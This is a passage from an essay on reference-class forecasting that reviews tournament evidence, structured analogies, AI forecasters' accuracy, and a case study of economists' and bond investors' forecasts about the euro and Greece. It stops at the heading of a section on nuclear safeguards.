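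The evidence for comparison classes in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles they had used. They submitted 6,714 explanations and ticked a box for 69% of them. In the main analysis, comparison classes were the only principle associated with significantly better scores. Two principles were associated with worse scores, including the post-mortem, a review of what went wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that people normally write post-mortems after inaccurate forecasts. That association therefore doesn't show that post-mortems cause bad forecasts. Comparison classes may not have caused the better scores either, because the forecasters who ticked that box may have been more careful.

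### Scoring the explanations by machine

A ticked box is also a poor record of how a forecaster reasoned. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used a computer to look for comparison classes in forecasters' explanations. Their preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, gives an example from a 2019 tournament question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017.

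For each of 100 questions, the researchers picked one explanation that used a comparison class and one that did not, then trained a model to tell them apart by their vocabulary. Words such as "year", "last", "average" and "between" were among the most useful. The model then estimated the probability that each explanation contained a comparison class. These estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, so they are rough, but they do not depend on what forecasters remember or claim about their own methods.

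Among 485 paid online forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation between a person's average score for using comparison classes and their accuracy was 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project's data, which covered 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year), it was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing that the researchers measured. In the fourth year, when they could compare the model with the tick boxes, the correlation with accuracy was 0.33 for the model's scores and 0.15 for the boxes. Squaring the first two correlations shows that use of comparison classes is associated with about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the 2019 tournament and about 10% in the Good Judgment Project.

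People who use comparison classes therefore tend to be somewhat more accurate, but it's unclear why. Longer explanations tend to get higher comparison-class scores, with a correlation above 0.7 in the 2019 data, and people who write more are also slightly better forecasters. If we take that correlation as 0.7 and hold length constant, the correlation between comparison-class score and accuracy falls from 0.18 to about 0.14. Intelligence, knowledge and effort could explain some of what remains. The Good Judgment Project also put its superforecasters in teams with one another, and teamwork improves accuracy on its own.

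A proper test would tell one random group to use comparison classes and leave another group alone. The training experiment comes closest, since Karvetski and colleagues found that trained people used comparison classes more. But once they allowed for length, training raised the average score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless the model failed to detect most of the change, this looks too small to explain much of training's benefit.

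The model can detect that a forecaster used a comparison class, but not whether the class was a good one. Someone who compared Anthropic's trust with the average restaurant could score as highly as someone who compared it with the Danish foundations. The correlation is therefore evidence that looking for precedents helps, but it doesn't show which precedents to choose when forecasting a new institution.

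Another of their measures, *dialectical complexity*, may be more useful for that. It is the extent to which an explanation sets opposing considerations against each other, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.20 in the 2019 tournament and 0.28 in the Good Judgment Project. These are again only correlations, but a forecaster who habitually weighs opposing considerations is likely to notice that a second reference class exists.

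### Forecasting from a few analogies

Tournament forecasters can often count past cases, but a new institution may have only two or three loose precedents. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure for this situation. They suspected that people who reason by analogy usually find one that supports their forecast and then stop looking. In an earlier working paper, Green and Armstrong (2004) give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The officials relied on Milford Haven in Britain, which they considered the most comparable site, although it had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

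In their procedure, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation with a list of possible outcomes and sends it to experts, preferably at least five. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can, without yet considering how similar they are. For each one, the expert then lists similarities and differences, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed outcome that best matches how the analogy turned out. The administrator makes the forecast by a fixed rule, which in this study was to take the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

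Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so experts would not recognise them. They compared 97 forecasts made this way with 106 from experts using unaided judgment. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
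| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes demanding 55% of revenues | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considering new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| New way of selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

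Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, by 14 percentage points on average, but most of that advantage came from the conflicts involving the athletes and the dam. Without those two, the average falls to 5 points, which is not much to rely on with so few conflicts.

Green and Armstrong also did not assign people to the methods at random. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who had been asked for analogies but could not think of any. These 44 were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so including them did not make the unaided group look worse. But the experts who could think of analogies may have known more about the subject, which may explain some of the method's advantage.

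The same doubt applies to the study's most quoted result. Forecasts were right 56% of the time when the expert gave at least two analogies, compared with 38% when the expert gave one. When the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, the figure was 60%, but there were only 23 such forecasts. Asking experts for a second analogy may not help if the higher accuracy comes from the kind of expert who already has two in mind. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

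Fixing the rule in advance seems to help. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. In 22 cases, the expert's forecast contradicted the outcome of the expert's own analogies, which resembles base-rate neglect. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas applying the rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

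### Weighting cases by similarity

Copying the closest analogy ignores everything else a forecaster knows. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested ways to use more of that knowledge. In their study of private-equity investment decisions, forming a reference class of analogies worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. Their second study, of film revenues, tested what they call similarity-based forecasting, which uses many past cases but gives more weight to those most like the new one. It produced better forecasts than regression models, the standard statistical method. According to McKinsey Quarterly, film executives often start by building a detailed case for their own film, and if they look at other films at all, they often do so after forming an impression.

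The same precedents can produce very different forecasts, depending on the method. Suppose a new oversight body has five precedents, which a forecaster rates 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1 out of 10 for similarity. The closest one closed within ten years, and the other four survived. Green and Armstrong's rule would predict closure. A simple count would give a survival rate of 80%, and weighting each case by its similarity would give (6 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 20, or 60%.

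The experiments differ on which rule is best. Green and Armstrong also pooled all 210 of their experts' analogies in four ways, three of them using the similarity ratings, and were right only 39% to 40% of the time. That is worse than the 46% they got from the closest analogy and seems to conflict with the film study. The difference may be due to chance, or to the number of analogies available. Film forecasters have a long list of earlier films, whereas more than half of Green and Armstrong's forecasts came from people who had thought of only one analogy, which left little to pool.

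Weighting eases Venn's dilemma between a narrow class and a broad one, because distant cases can stay in the class without counting for much. But it also makes a small class effectively smaller. The five precedents above carry about as much information as three and a half equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The similarity ratings behind the weights can also be hard to check. Researchers can test whether films that people rate as similar earn similar amounts, but there are too few outcomes to run such a test for controlling trusts or world panels on AI. Two forecasters can therefore each insist on their own weights, just as they could insist on their own reference classes.

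### How far the evidence reaches

Chang and colleagues argue that their results support the outside view even for events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. This is a fair reply to the claim that no political event has a useful base rate, but the questions had short deadlines. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) notes that most concerned events between a month and a year away. In the 2019 tournament, questions stayed open for 97 days on average. On questions like these, a forecaster can often count how many times something happened in earlier periods of the same length.

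Short-term questions are also a poor test of views about how long institutions last. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an institution still in existence ends in the next year. Suppose one forecaster thinks a new oversight body has a hazard rate of 5% and another thinks it is 20%. If these rates stay constant, the first forecaster gives the body a 60% chance of lasting ten years and the second gives it 11%. But if asked whether the body will end within three months, the first would say about 1% and the second about 5%. If it survives, as both expect, both will have nearly perfect Brier scores. It would take a great many such questions to find out which forecaster understands institutions better.

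Nobody appears to have published a dataset that scores forecasts about newly created institutions separately. The organisers of the 2019 tournament asked 399 questions, which Karvetski and colleagues sort into 279 on politics and international relations, 55 on economics and finance, 31 on health, 19 on natural science and climate, and 15 on technology. Some of the political questions may well concern new institutions, but this breakdown doesn't show how forecasters did on them. Researchers could go through past questions and label the relevant ones with fairly little effort, but they would still have few questions about whether an institution lasted ten years or did its job.

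The experimental question closest to forecasting an institution with no precedent is probably the supermarket one in Green and Armstrong's table. A manufacturer had proposed a novel arrangement to a supermarket chain, and experts predicted whether the chain would agree to it. Forecasts using structured analogies were right half the time, compared with 38% for unaided judgment and 33% for chance. But the first two figures are based on 12 and 17 forecasts, and the question was only whether the deal would start.

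Kokotajlo reviewed the tournament evidence and concluded that it does not directly show whether reference classes help with long-range questions about AI. He still recommended using the outside view far more, because good forecasters' methods looked like general skills. He also cited a smaller tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, in which simple algorithms beat all the experts. Some of those algorithms extended a trend, and Kokotajlo counted their success as strong evidence for the outside view. Under the stricter usage he proposed two years later, extending a trend is not reference class forecasting, so the tournament is weaker evidence about reference classes than he first thought.

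### The AI milestones that superforecasters thought unlikely

Skilled forecasters can do badly when a field changes quickly, as a tournament held in 2022 shows. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the institute's scores for them. Four of those questions were about AI milestones, and the table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

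| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

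Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. They gave the Olympiad result a chance of about 1 in 43, and the experts gave it about 1 in 12. A low probability is not necessarily a mistake when the event happens, but all four surprises were in the same direction. They still count for less than four independent errors, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused them all.

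Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The scores therefore don't show that experts are more reliable when a field is new. They also don't show whether a reference class misled the superforecasters, because they are based on the probabilities people gave, not how they arrived at them.

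Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would probably also do well on most short-term questions about institutions, but it would miss every founding and collapse.

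The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the short-range questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and people's estimates of the long-term risks. The long-range questions have no answers yet, so skill may still matter over long periods. But a good tournament record is so far only weak evidence that someone will be right about whether a trust or an international agency survives for a decade. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, though it did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended trends.

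### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have since become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions that tournaments usually ask. They were still behind in 2025, so they caught up quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, on a scale where forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Expert forecasters were still significantly better. In a Metaculus contest in the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot makers competed on 348 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 96 of the same questions and clearly beat the bots.

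A year later, the best models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the institute's July 2026 report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. As recently as October 2025, superforecasters had led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

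Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, found that 442 of its 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Parity on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how well people or machines forecast without a price to start from. Markets rarely exist on whether a new institution will survive, so a forecaster needs another starting point.

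The contests for AI systems have the same limits as the earlier tournaments. Lu's questions had an average of 38 days to run, and none of Lu's seven categories was for new institutions. Metaculus gives one typical question from its spring 2026 contest, which was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. OpenAI is an unusual company, but the question concerns only one filing within a few months. It would be much harder to forecast whether the company's unusual governance would survive the sale of shares, and that forecast would take years to score.

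Much less is known about how language models choose their base rates. Researchers often tell them to use one without saying how to choose it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that casts the model as a superforecaster who starts with "reference or comparison classes of similar events". Another prompt tells the model to give the base rate if it cannot answer. Neither prompt helps the model choose when a question has several plausible base rates. A model asked about Anthropic's trust could follow the first prompt using either the Danish foundations or Google's panel as its reference class.

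Nobody seems to have measured which reference class a model picks in such a case. Researchers could easily do this by putting the same question to several models a few hundred times, in different words, and recording the precedents they name and the probabilities they give. The results would matter for how people use these systems, because Metaculus found that combining several forecasts was among the best practices of bot makers. Combining forecasts reduces errors that differ from one forecast to the next. If every run of a model starts from the Danish foundations, averaging a hundred runs won't correct the error that comes from using them, and the close agreement between the runs will make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

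## The euro: sceptical economists and trusting bond markets

Tournament questions usually close within months, but forecasts about the euro go back more than thirty years, and most of them can now be checked. In the 1990s economists argued over whether a group of European countries would replace their own currencies with a shared one, whether it would last, and whether it would harm them. Any new institution raises roughly the same questions about whether it will be founded, survive and perform well. Investors also made a forecast each time they decided how much interest to demand from a government that had joined. Many of the economists underestimated how long the euro would last, and investors badly overestimated how safe it was to lend to Greece.

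A committee led by Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, proposed the plan for Economic and Monetary Union (EMU) in April 1989. Governments agreed the Maastricht Treaty in December 1991. It required a country to pass tests of its inflation, interest rates, exchange rate and public finances before joining. For example, its budget deficit could not exceed 3% of GDP, and its debt could not exceed 60%. Eleven countries permanently fixed their exchange rates in January 1999, Greece followed in 2001, and euro notes and coins were introduced in January 2002.

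### What American economists expected

*The euro* (Jonung and Drea, 2008) reviews what economists living in the United States wrote about the plan for the euro between 1989 and 2002. The 2008 draft covered about 190 publications, more than 140 by academics and about 50 by economists at the Federal Reserve. The version that the European Commission published (Jonung and Drea, 2009) put the total at about 170. The title comes from the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, who had sorted American commentators into three camps: it can't happen, it's a bad idea, and it can't last.

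The result is a survey of opinion, which is less useful than a scored record. Few of the economists gave a probability, and many gave no date. Still, the two groups clearly differed. Federal Reserve economists mostly wrote short, descriptive pieces, liked the idea of a single currency, and expected delays. The academics wrote long papers with models and statistical tests, asked whether the currency would be a good thing, and mostly concluded that it wouldn't.

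Patricia Pollard, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made one of the more precise forecasts in 1995. Only Germany and Luxembourg had met all the treaty's criteria in 1994, so she ruled out a start in 1997, thought a delay of at least two years most likely, and saw only a remote prospect of the union fully operating before the end of the decade. It began in January 1999, so she was right about 1997 and the delay but too pessimistic about the decade. She also saw that governments could relax either the timetable or the criteria, according to the bank's press release on her article, *What's the Fate of the Economic Monetary Union?* (1995). They relaxed the criteria, and in 1998 admitted Belgium and Italy with debts of about 120% of GDP, twice the limit. In *Decision Time for European Monetary Union*, Whitt (1997) also saw little chance that most countries would meet a strict reading of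 the criteria, but thought that at least a small union would probably start in 1999 if French and German leaders stayed committed. Whitt's forecast was better because it treated the criteria as rules that governments could reinterpret.

In 1994 Barry Eichengreen and Jeffry Frieden thought it unlikely that all twelve countries then in the European Union would share a currency by 1999. They were right, since Britain, Denmark and Greece stayed out at first. But they thought the most likely outcome was a "mini-EMU" of France, Germany and a few northern neighbours, set up outside the treaty. Instead, eleven countries, including Italy, Spain and Portugal, started together under the treaty.

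The best-known sceptic was Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist. In 1992, according to Jonung and Drea, he thought it highly improbable that Europe would begin the new century with a successful monetary union. By 1997, in *EMU and International Conflict*, he thought the union increasingly likely to start and worried mainly about its effects. If demand for one country's goods fell, it could no longer let its currency weaken or cut its own interest rates, and the treaty's limits on deficits would stop it from spending enough to recover. He expected its government to quarrel with its neighbours over monetary policy and who should pay. He also expected pressure for higher inflation, and eventually a federal state with its own foreign policy. He called war within Europe "abhorrent but not impossible", and pointed out that political union had not saved the United States from civil war.

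Others doubted that the currency would survive. Charles Calomiris argued in 1998 that weak banks and pension systems, particularly in Italy and Spain, made a collapse likely. Cohen (2000), in *Beyond EMU*, reports a remark attributed to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the euro would come but would not be sustainable. Maurice Obstfeld was among the exceptions. He wrote in 1997 that the union was highly vulnerable to shocks that hit some members and not others, but might succeed and bring Europe closer together.

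### Optimum currency areas

Most of the academics relied on the theory of *optimum currency areas*, which Robert Mundell began in 1961. The theory is about which regions would do better with one currency than with several. Suppose buyers turn from Spanish goods to German ones. If Spain has its own currency, the currency falls, Spanish goods become cheaper abroad, and the central bank can cut interest rates to revive demand at home. If Spain and Germany share a currency, Spain has no exchange rate with Germany that can fall and no interest rate of its own to cut. Unemployment in Spain then rises unless enough Spanish workers move to Germany, Spanish wages fall far enough, or a common government taxes the booming region and sends enough money to the depressed one.

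In the theory, countries weigh this cost against the benefits of easier trade, such as no longer having to change money or worry about exchange rates. *The EMU* (Graboyes, 1990) describes two other tests. Ronald McKinnon thought a shared currency made most sense for countries that trade heavily with each other, because a change in their exchange rate would affect the general price level at home. Charles Kindleberger thought the case for one depended on whether people feel they belong to the same political community.

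The usual comparison was with the United States, which has a single currency and very different regions. Feldstein (2009) recalled in *Reflections on Americans' Views of the Euro Ex Ante* that when New England lost its shoe industry, its population fell relative to the rest of the country. Language and national loyalty make such migration much rarer between European countries. The United States also has a large federal budget that offsets part of a region's lost income, and Europe had nothing like it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Jeffrey Sachs estimated in 1991 that when a region's income falls by a dollar, its people pay 34 cents less in federal tax and receive 6 cents more in federal transfers, which offsets 40 cents of the loss. Another estimate put the offset at 28 cents.

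These were sensible reasons to expect trouble, but the comparison with the United States made Europe's prospects look worse than it should have. Hugh Rockoff calculated that the United States took about 150 years to become an optimum currency area, so the America of the 1990s was a poor match for a union that hadn't yet begun. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued that sharing a currency increases trade and makes countries' business cycles more alike, so a country that fails the tests before joining may pass them afterwards. Peter Kenen objected that the theory compared a single currency with freely floating ones. Europe's actual alternative was a system of pegged exchange rates, which speculators had broken in 1992 and 1993.

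A more basic problem with forecasting from the theory is that it is about whether countries would gain from sharing a currency, and governments often do things that economists think will make them worse off. A forecaster asking whether the euro would start needed to look at treaties and political promises. The obvious precedent was discouraging, since European governments had adopted a plan in the early 1970s to reach monetary union by 1980 and then abandoned it. That plan had no binding treaty behind it, but the euro had the Maastricht Treaty, which set January 1999 as the latest starting date for the countries that qualified.

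### Earlier monetary unions

To judge whether the euro would survive, economists could look at other monetary unions. Graboyes examined twelve, of which four had failed and eight still existed or had grown into a national currency. The failures were colonial New England, the Latin Monetary Union of France and its neighbours, the Scandinavian Monetary Union, and the East African Currency Area. In all four, several members of roughly similar economic size could each issue money that the others had to accept. Metal standards or outside rules limited how much they issued for a time, but when these weakened, members issued too much. Near the end of the Scandinavian union, for example, Denmark and Norway were shipping small coins to Sweden, where the currency was worth more.

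In the eight unions that survived, one authority effectively controlled monetary policy, usually because one member was much bigger than the rest. Liechtenstein, for example, uses the Swiss franc and leaves policy to the Swiss. Graboyes noted that Germany had only about a quarter of the Common Market's output and could not dictate policy to the other members.

The euro could therefore go in either group. A forecaster who thought the four failed unions collapsed for lack of a dominant member would put the euro with them. None of the four survived, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next such union a 1 in 6 chance. A forecaster who thought a single monetary authority mattered most would put the euro with the eight survivors, which gives 9 in 10. In 1990 Graboyes saw no sign of such an authority, but the Maastricht Treaty then created one, the European Central Bank, so by his own account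 of why unions fail, the euro's prospects had improved a lot. Even so, 9 in 10 is too confident, because several of the survivors were arrangements between a country and a tiny neighbour, and nobody had tried a common central bank among large, rich countries.

A later failure fits his explanation too. Åslund (2016), in *Lessons from the Collapse of the Ruble Zone*, describes how the ruble stayed in use after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, while fifteen independent central banks were free to issue ruble credits. This caused hyperinflation, and most of the countries left the ruble zone in 1993. The collapse is often cited as a warning against sharing a currency without sharing a government, but it also shows the danger of letting fifteen central banks issue the same currency.

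Cohen compared seven unions, several of them also on Graboyes's list, and found little sign that the standard economic criteria determined which ones lasted. Politics mattered more, and a union could last if it had a locally dominant state willing to keep it going, or if its members had enough other ties that leaving would mean losing far more than a shared currency. The East Caribbean union had survived because of such ties, and the European Union had many more of them.

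Larger samples helped less than one might expect, because exit looks common if colonies are counted and very rare if they aren't. In *Checking Out*, Rose (2007) counted almost seventy countries or territories that had left a currency union since the Second World War and over sixty that had stayed. The leavers tended to be larger, richer and more democratic, which seems a bad sign for the euro. In *Have a Break, Have a ... National Currency*, Nitsch (2004) followed 245 pairs of countries with a common currency between 1948 and 1997 and found that 128 had split. But many of those splits came with the end of an empire, and Nitsch found that a change in a member's political status made a split more likely. The historian Richard Roberts looked instead at sovereigns that had joined a union, and wrote in *Old Money* that in nearly every currency union in history they didn't leave, the Pope being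 the exception.

Specialists knew that none of these classes fitted well. Bordo and Jonung (1997), in *The history of monetary regimes*, concluded that EMU had no clear historical precedent, and Eichengreen (2008), in *Sui Generis EMU*, agreed nine years after the currency began. Eichengreen's comparison with the gold standard shows why this mattered. Countries on gold kept their own currencies, so a government could leave by changing what its money was worth in gold. A government leaving the euro would first have to create a currency, while its citizens rushed to move their savings abroad.

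### A badly timed verdict

In December 2008 Jonung and Drea wrote that the pessimistic forecasts had not come true. They mainly blamed optimum currency area theory for leading economists to compare an unfinished union with a finished one and to overlook the political will behind the euro. They also suspected that some Americans feared a rival to the dollar, and that gloomy forecasts sell better than cheerful ones.

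The authors had their own reasons to like the result. Jonung was a research adviser in the Commission's economics department, although they stated that the opinions were theirs alone. He also knew the weak points of the euro's design. *The Future of EMU*, which he wrote with Michael Bordo in 1999, lists the lack of a central lender of last resort (an institution that lends in a panic when nobody else will) and of a central supervisor for the financial system.

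They published their paper in Econ Journal Watch in January 2010, and in the abstract they still judged that the euro had gone ["much better"](S10) than many had predicted.

The retitled *It Can't Happen, It's a Bad Idea, It Won't Last* appeared three months after a new Greek government announced that its deficit would be more than 12% of GDP, about twice the previous estimate. By May 2010 Greece needed rescue loans, and Ireland and Portugal soon needed them too. Angry Bear's *Contra Euro 2/n* (2022) calls the paper's declaration of victory "spectacularly ill-timed".

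Masini (2018), in *It Can't Happen, It's a Bad Idea, It Won't Last*, made the critics' case at greater length. Masini agreed with Jonung and Drea that some American arguments had been too static, but thought Europeans should have taken others more seriously, especially those about the missing transfers and the central bank's narrow mandate. Jerry Jordan of the Federal Reserve had correctly warned in 1997 that differences in borrowing costs would make things worse for the most indebted countries. Masini also found that nearly all the Americans overlooked the danger of combining one monetary policy with many national bank supervisors, although banks were at the centre of the crises in Ireland and Spain.

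Jonung and Drea kept to their explanation when they replied to nine commentators in *The Euro*, writing that almost all of them agreed that optimum currency area theory had been a major source of the pessimism. That may be so, but a theory that is a poor guide to whether governments will found a union can still help predict the problems the union will face.

### The forecasts of a Greek exit

The crisis revived the prediction that the euro would not last. In spring 2010, The International Economy (2010) asked five thinkers whether the currency would still be around in five years, and ran an article by Feldstein under a line calling the currency "bound to fail". A year earlier, Feldstein had said he never claimed the union would inevitably collapse.

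Greece looked likely to be the first country to leave the euro. In February 2012 Willem Buiter and Ebrahim Rahbari, economists at Citigroup, popularised the word "Grexit" and put the chance of a Greek exit at 50% over the next 18 months. In late July they raised it to about 90% over the next 12 to 18 months. That same week Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the central bank offered to buy the bonds of troubled members under certain conditions. Greece stayed, so a 90% forecast of its exit scores 0.81 on the scale where a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

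No reference class came close to supporting 90%. If all of Nitsch's 245 pairs had existed for the whole period, losing 128 in fifty years would mean a hazard rate of about 1.5% a year, or roughly 2% over 18 months. Rose also found that exits don't usually come with sharp economic movements, so a deep recession was weaker evidence of an approaching exit than it seemed. But 2% would have been too low for Greece in 2012, when voters were turning to parties that rejected the terms of the rescue and depositors were emptying their accounts. Three years later Greece closed its banks for three weeks, and the German finance minister proposed that it leave temporarily. A forecaster who started at 2% and moved to 20% or 30% would have taken the danger seriously and still scored far better than Citigroup.

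### How the three predictions stand in 2026

The prediction that the euro would not start was wrong, and so far, after almost 28 years, so is the prediction that it would not last. The euro has 21 members, after Croatia joined in 2023 and Bulgaria in January 2026, and none has left. It survived partly because it acquired things the sceptics had said it lacked, including a permanent rescue fund and a common supervisor for its large banks. Someone who predicted in 1998 that the original design could not survive could reasonably claim to have been right.

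Feldstein's prediction of harm was his most accurate. Greek output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment passed 27% in Greece and 26% in Spain while it was about 5% in Germany. The countries in trouble could not devalue, their neighbours resented lending to them, and governments argued over both, much as Feldstein had described. His other predictions were less accurate. Inflation averaged under 2% in the euro's first twenty years, and there is no federal European state. Feldstein said correctly in 2009 that he had never predicted a war, though he had called war too real a possibility to ignore.

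It is harder to say whether the euro did more harm than good, because nobody can observe a Europe that kept its old currencies. If Greece had kept the drachma, it could have devalued, but lenders would also have charged it more, so it might have borrowed less. Even the gain in trade is uncertain. Campbell and Chentsov (2020), in *Breaking Badly*, cite an estimate that the euro raised trade between its members by 50%. They argue that large estimates for currency unions reflect wars and other political upheavals that happened at the same time.

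### What investors believed about Greece

While economists worried about the euro, investors were lending to its weakest members on almost the same terms as to its strongest. The table uses Eurostat's annual average yields on ten-year government bonds. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it and holding it until the government repays it.

| Year | Greece | Germany | Gap in percentage points |
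|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8.5% | 4.6% | 3.9 |
| 2001 | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| 2005 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 0.2 |
| 2009 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.0 |
| 2010 | 9.1% | 2.7% | 6.4 |
| 2012 | 22.5% | 1.5% | 21.0 |

Much of the fall in the gap after 1998 was justified. Investors had demanded extra interest from Greece partly because the drachma might lose value, and the euro removed that risk for as long as Greece kept the currency. But the gap also had to cover the risk that Greece would not repay, and by 2005 hardly anything was left to cover it. If a default would cost lenders half their money, a gap of 0.24 percentage points (the 2005 figure before rounding) compensates them for a default risk of about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years. Investors probably thought the risk was even lower, since they usually want some reward for bearing risk as well.

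Bad news did little to change bond investors' minds. In 2004 Greece admitted that its deficits had exceeded the 3% limit in the years on which other governments had judged its application to join the euro. The following year, the gap between Greek and German bond yields was still only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Reinhart and Rogoff

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *This Time Is Different* in 2009, just as the Greek crisis was beginning. They collected records of government defaults, banking crises, inflation and currency crashes in 66 countries, in some cases over eight centuries. They counted at least 250 defaults on foreign debt and 68 on domestic debt since 1800 alone. They argued that before most crises, investors and officials persuade themselves that the old rules no longer apply because they are smarter than their predecessors or have learned from past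 mistakes.

Greece has one of the worst records in their data, with five defaults or reschedulings and about half of all the years since its independence spent in default. The share of years in default is a poor base rate for a new default because it mostly reflects how long Greece took to settle with its creditors. The five episodes form three stretches, from 1826 to 1878, from 1894 to 1897 and from 1932 to 1964. Between 1879 and 2000 Greece spent about 85 years out of default and entered it twice. That is 2.4% a year, or about a one in five chance over ten years, which is roughly four times the risk the bond market was charging for in 2005.

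Investors also had a reasonable reference class, the twelve countries that used the euro in 2002. None of them had begun a default since the Second World War, a record of more than 600 country-years. By the rule of succession, that gives Greece a default risk of about 0.15% a year, or 1.5% over ten years. But most of those governments had borrowed largely in currencies they could print, and a government that can print its currency can always repay, if only in money that buys less. Once Greece joined the euro, it owed money that only the European Central Bank could create, and governments that owe money they can't create have defaulted many times.

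In March 2012 Greece replaced about 200 billion euros of bonds with new ones that had less than half the face value. A single default doesn't prove that a 5% forecast was wrong. But yields had also nearly converged in Portugal, Ireland, Spain and Italy, and all of them rose sharply within a couple of years, which suggests that investors had not been looking closely at any of these countries. Or investors may have expected other governments to pay, despite a treaty rule against bailouts. If so, they were partly right, because rescue loans helped Greece repay in full the bonds that fell due in 2010 and 2011.

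Most of the serious criticism of Reinhart and Rogoff's work concerns a separate paper, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), which has no bearing on the dates of Greek defaults. It reported that economies shrank slightly on average when public debt was above 90% of GDP. In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found that a spreadsheet error had left out five countries. They also objected to missing years and to how the paper weighted countries. Their corrected average was growth of 2.2%. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their other choices.

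Two other limits matter more for forecasting. First, countries do change, as Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledge. France defaulted eight times before 1800 and has since become one of the safest borrowers in Europe, so someone who thought in 2001 that Greece was making the same transition had a real precedent. Second, a catalogue of crises can show that people often say "this time is different" before a crash, but to learn how often they say it and turn out to be right, one would also need a list of the booms that ended quietly.

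### One novelty and two opposite effects

The sceptics who predicted a break-up gave too little weight to what was new about the euro. Members of the Latin and Scandinavian unions had kept their own central banks and money, so they could leave by refusing their neighbours' coins. Greece had no money of its own to fall back on. The investors gave too much weight to novelty, treating an existing borrower as safe because it had a new currency. Both groups misjudged the effect of Greece's inability to issue its own currency, which made it harder for Greece to leave the euro and easier for it to default.

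Even without hindsight, a forecaster could have treated default and leaving the euro as separate events. In the early 1840s, eight American states defaulted on their debts, and all of them kept using the dollar. Still, one currency cannot prove a general rule, and it is easy to choose the right reference class once the outcome is known.

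## Nuclear safeguards: the arms spread that forecasters expected

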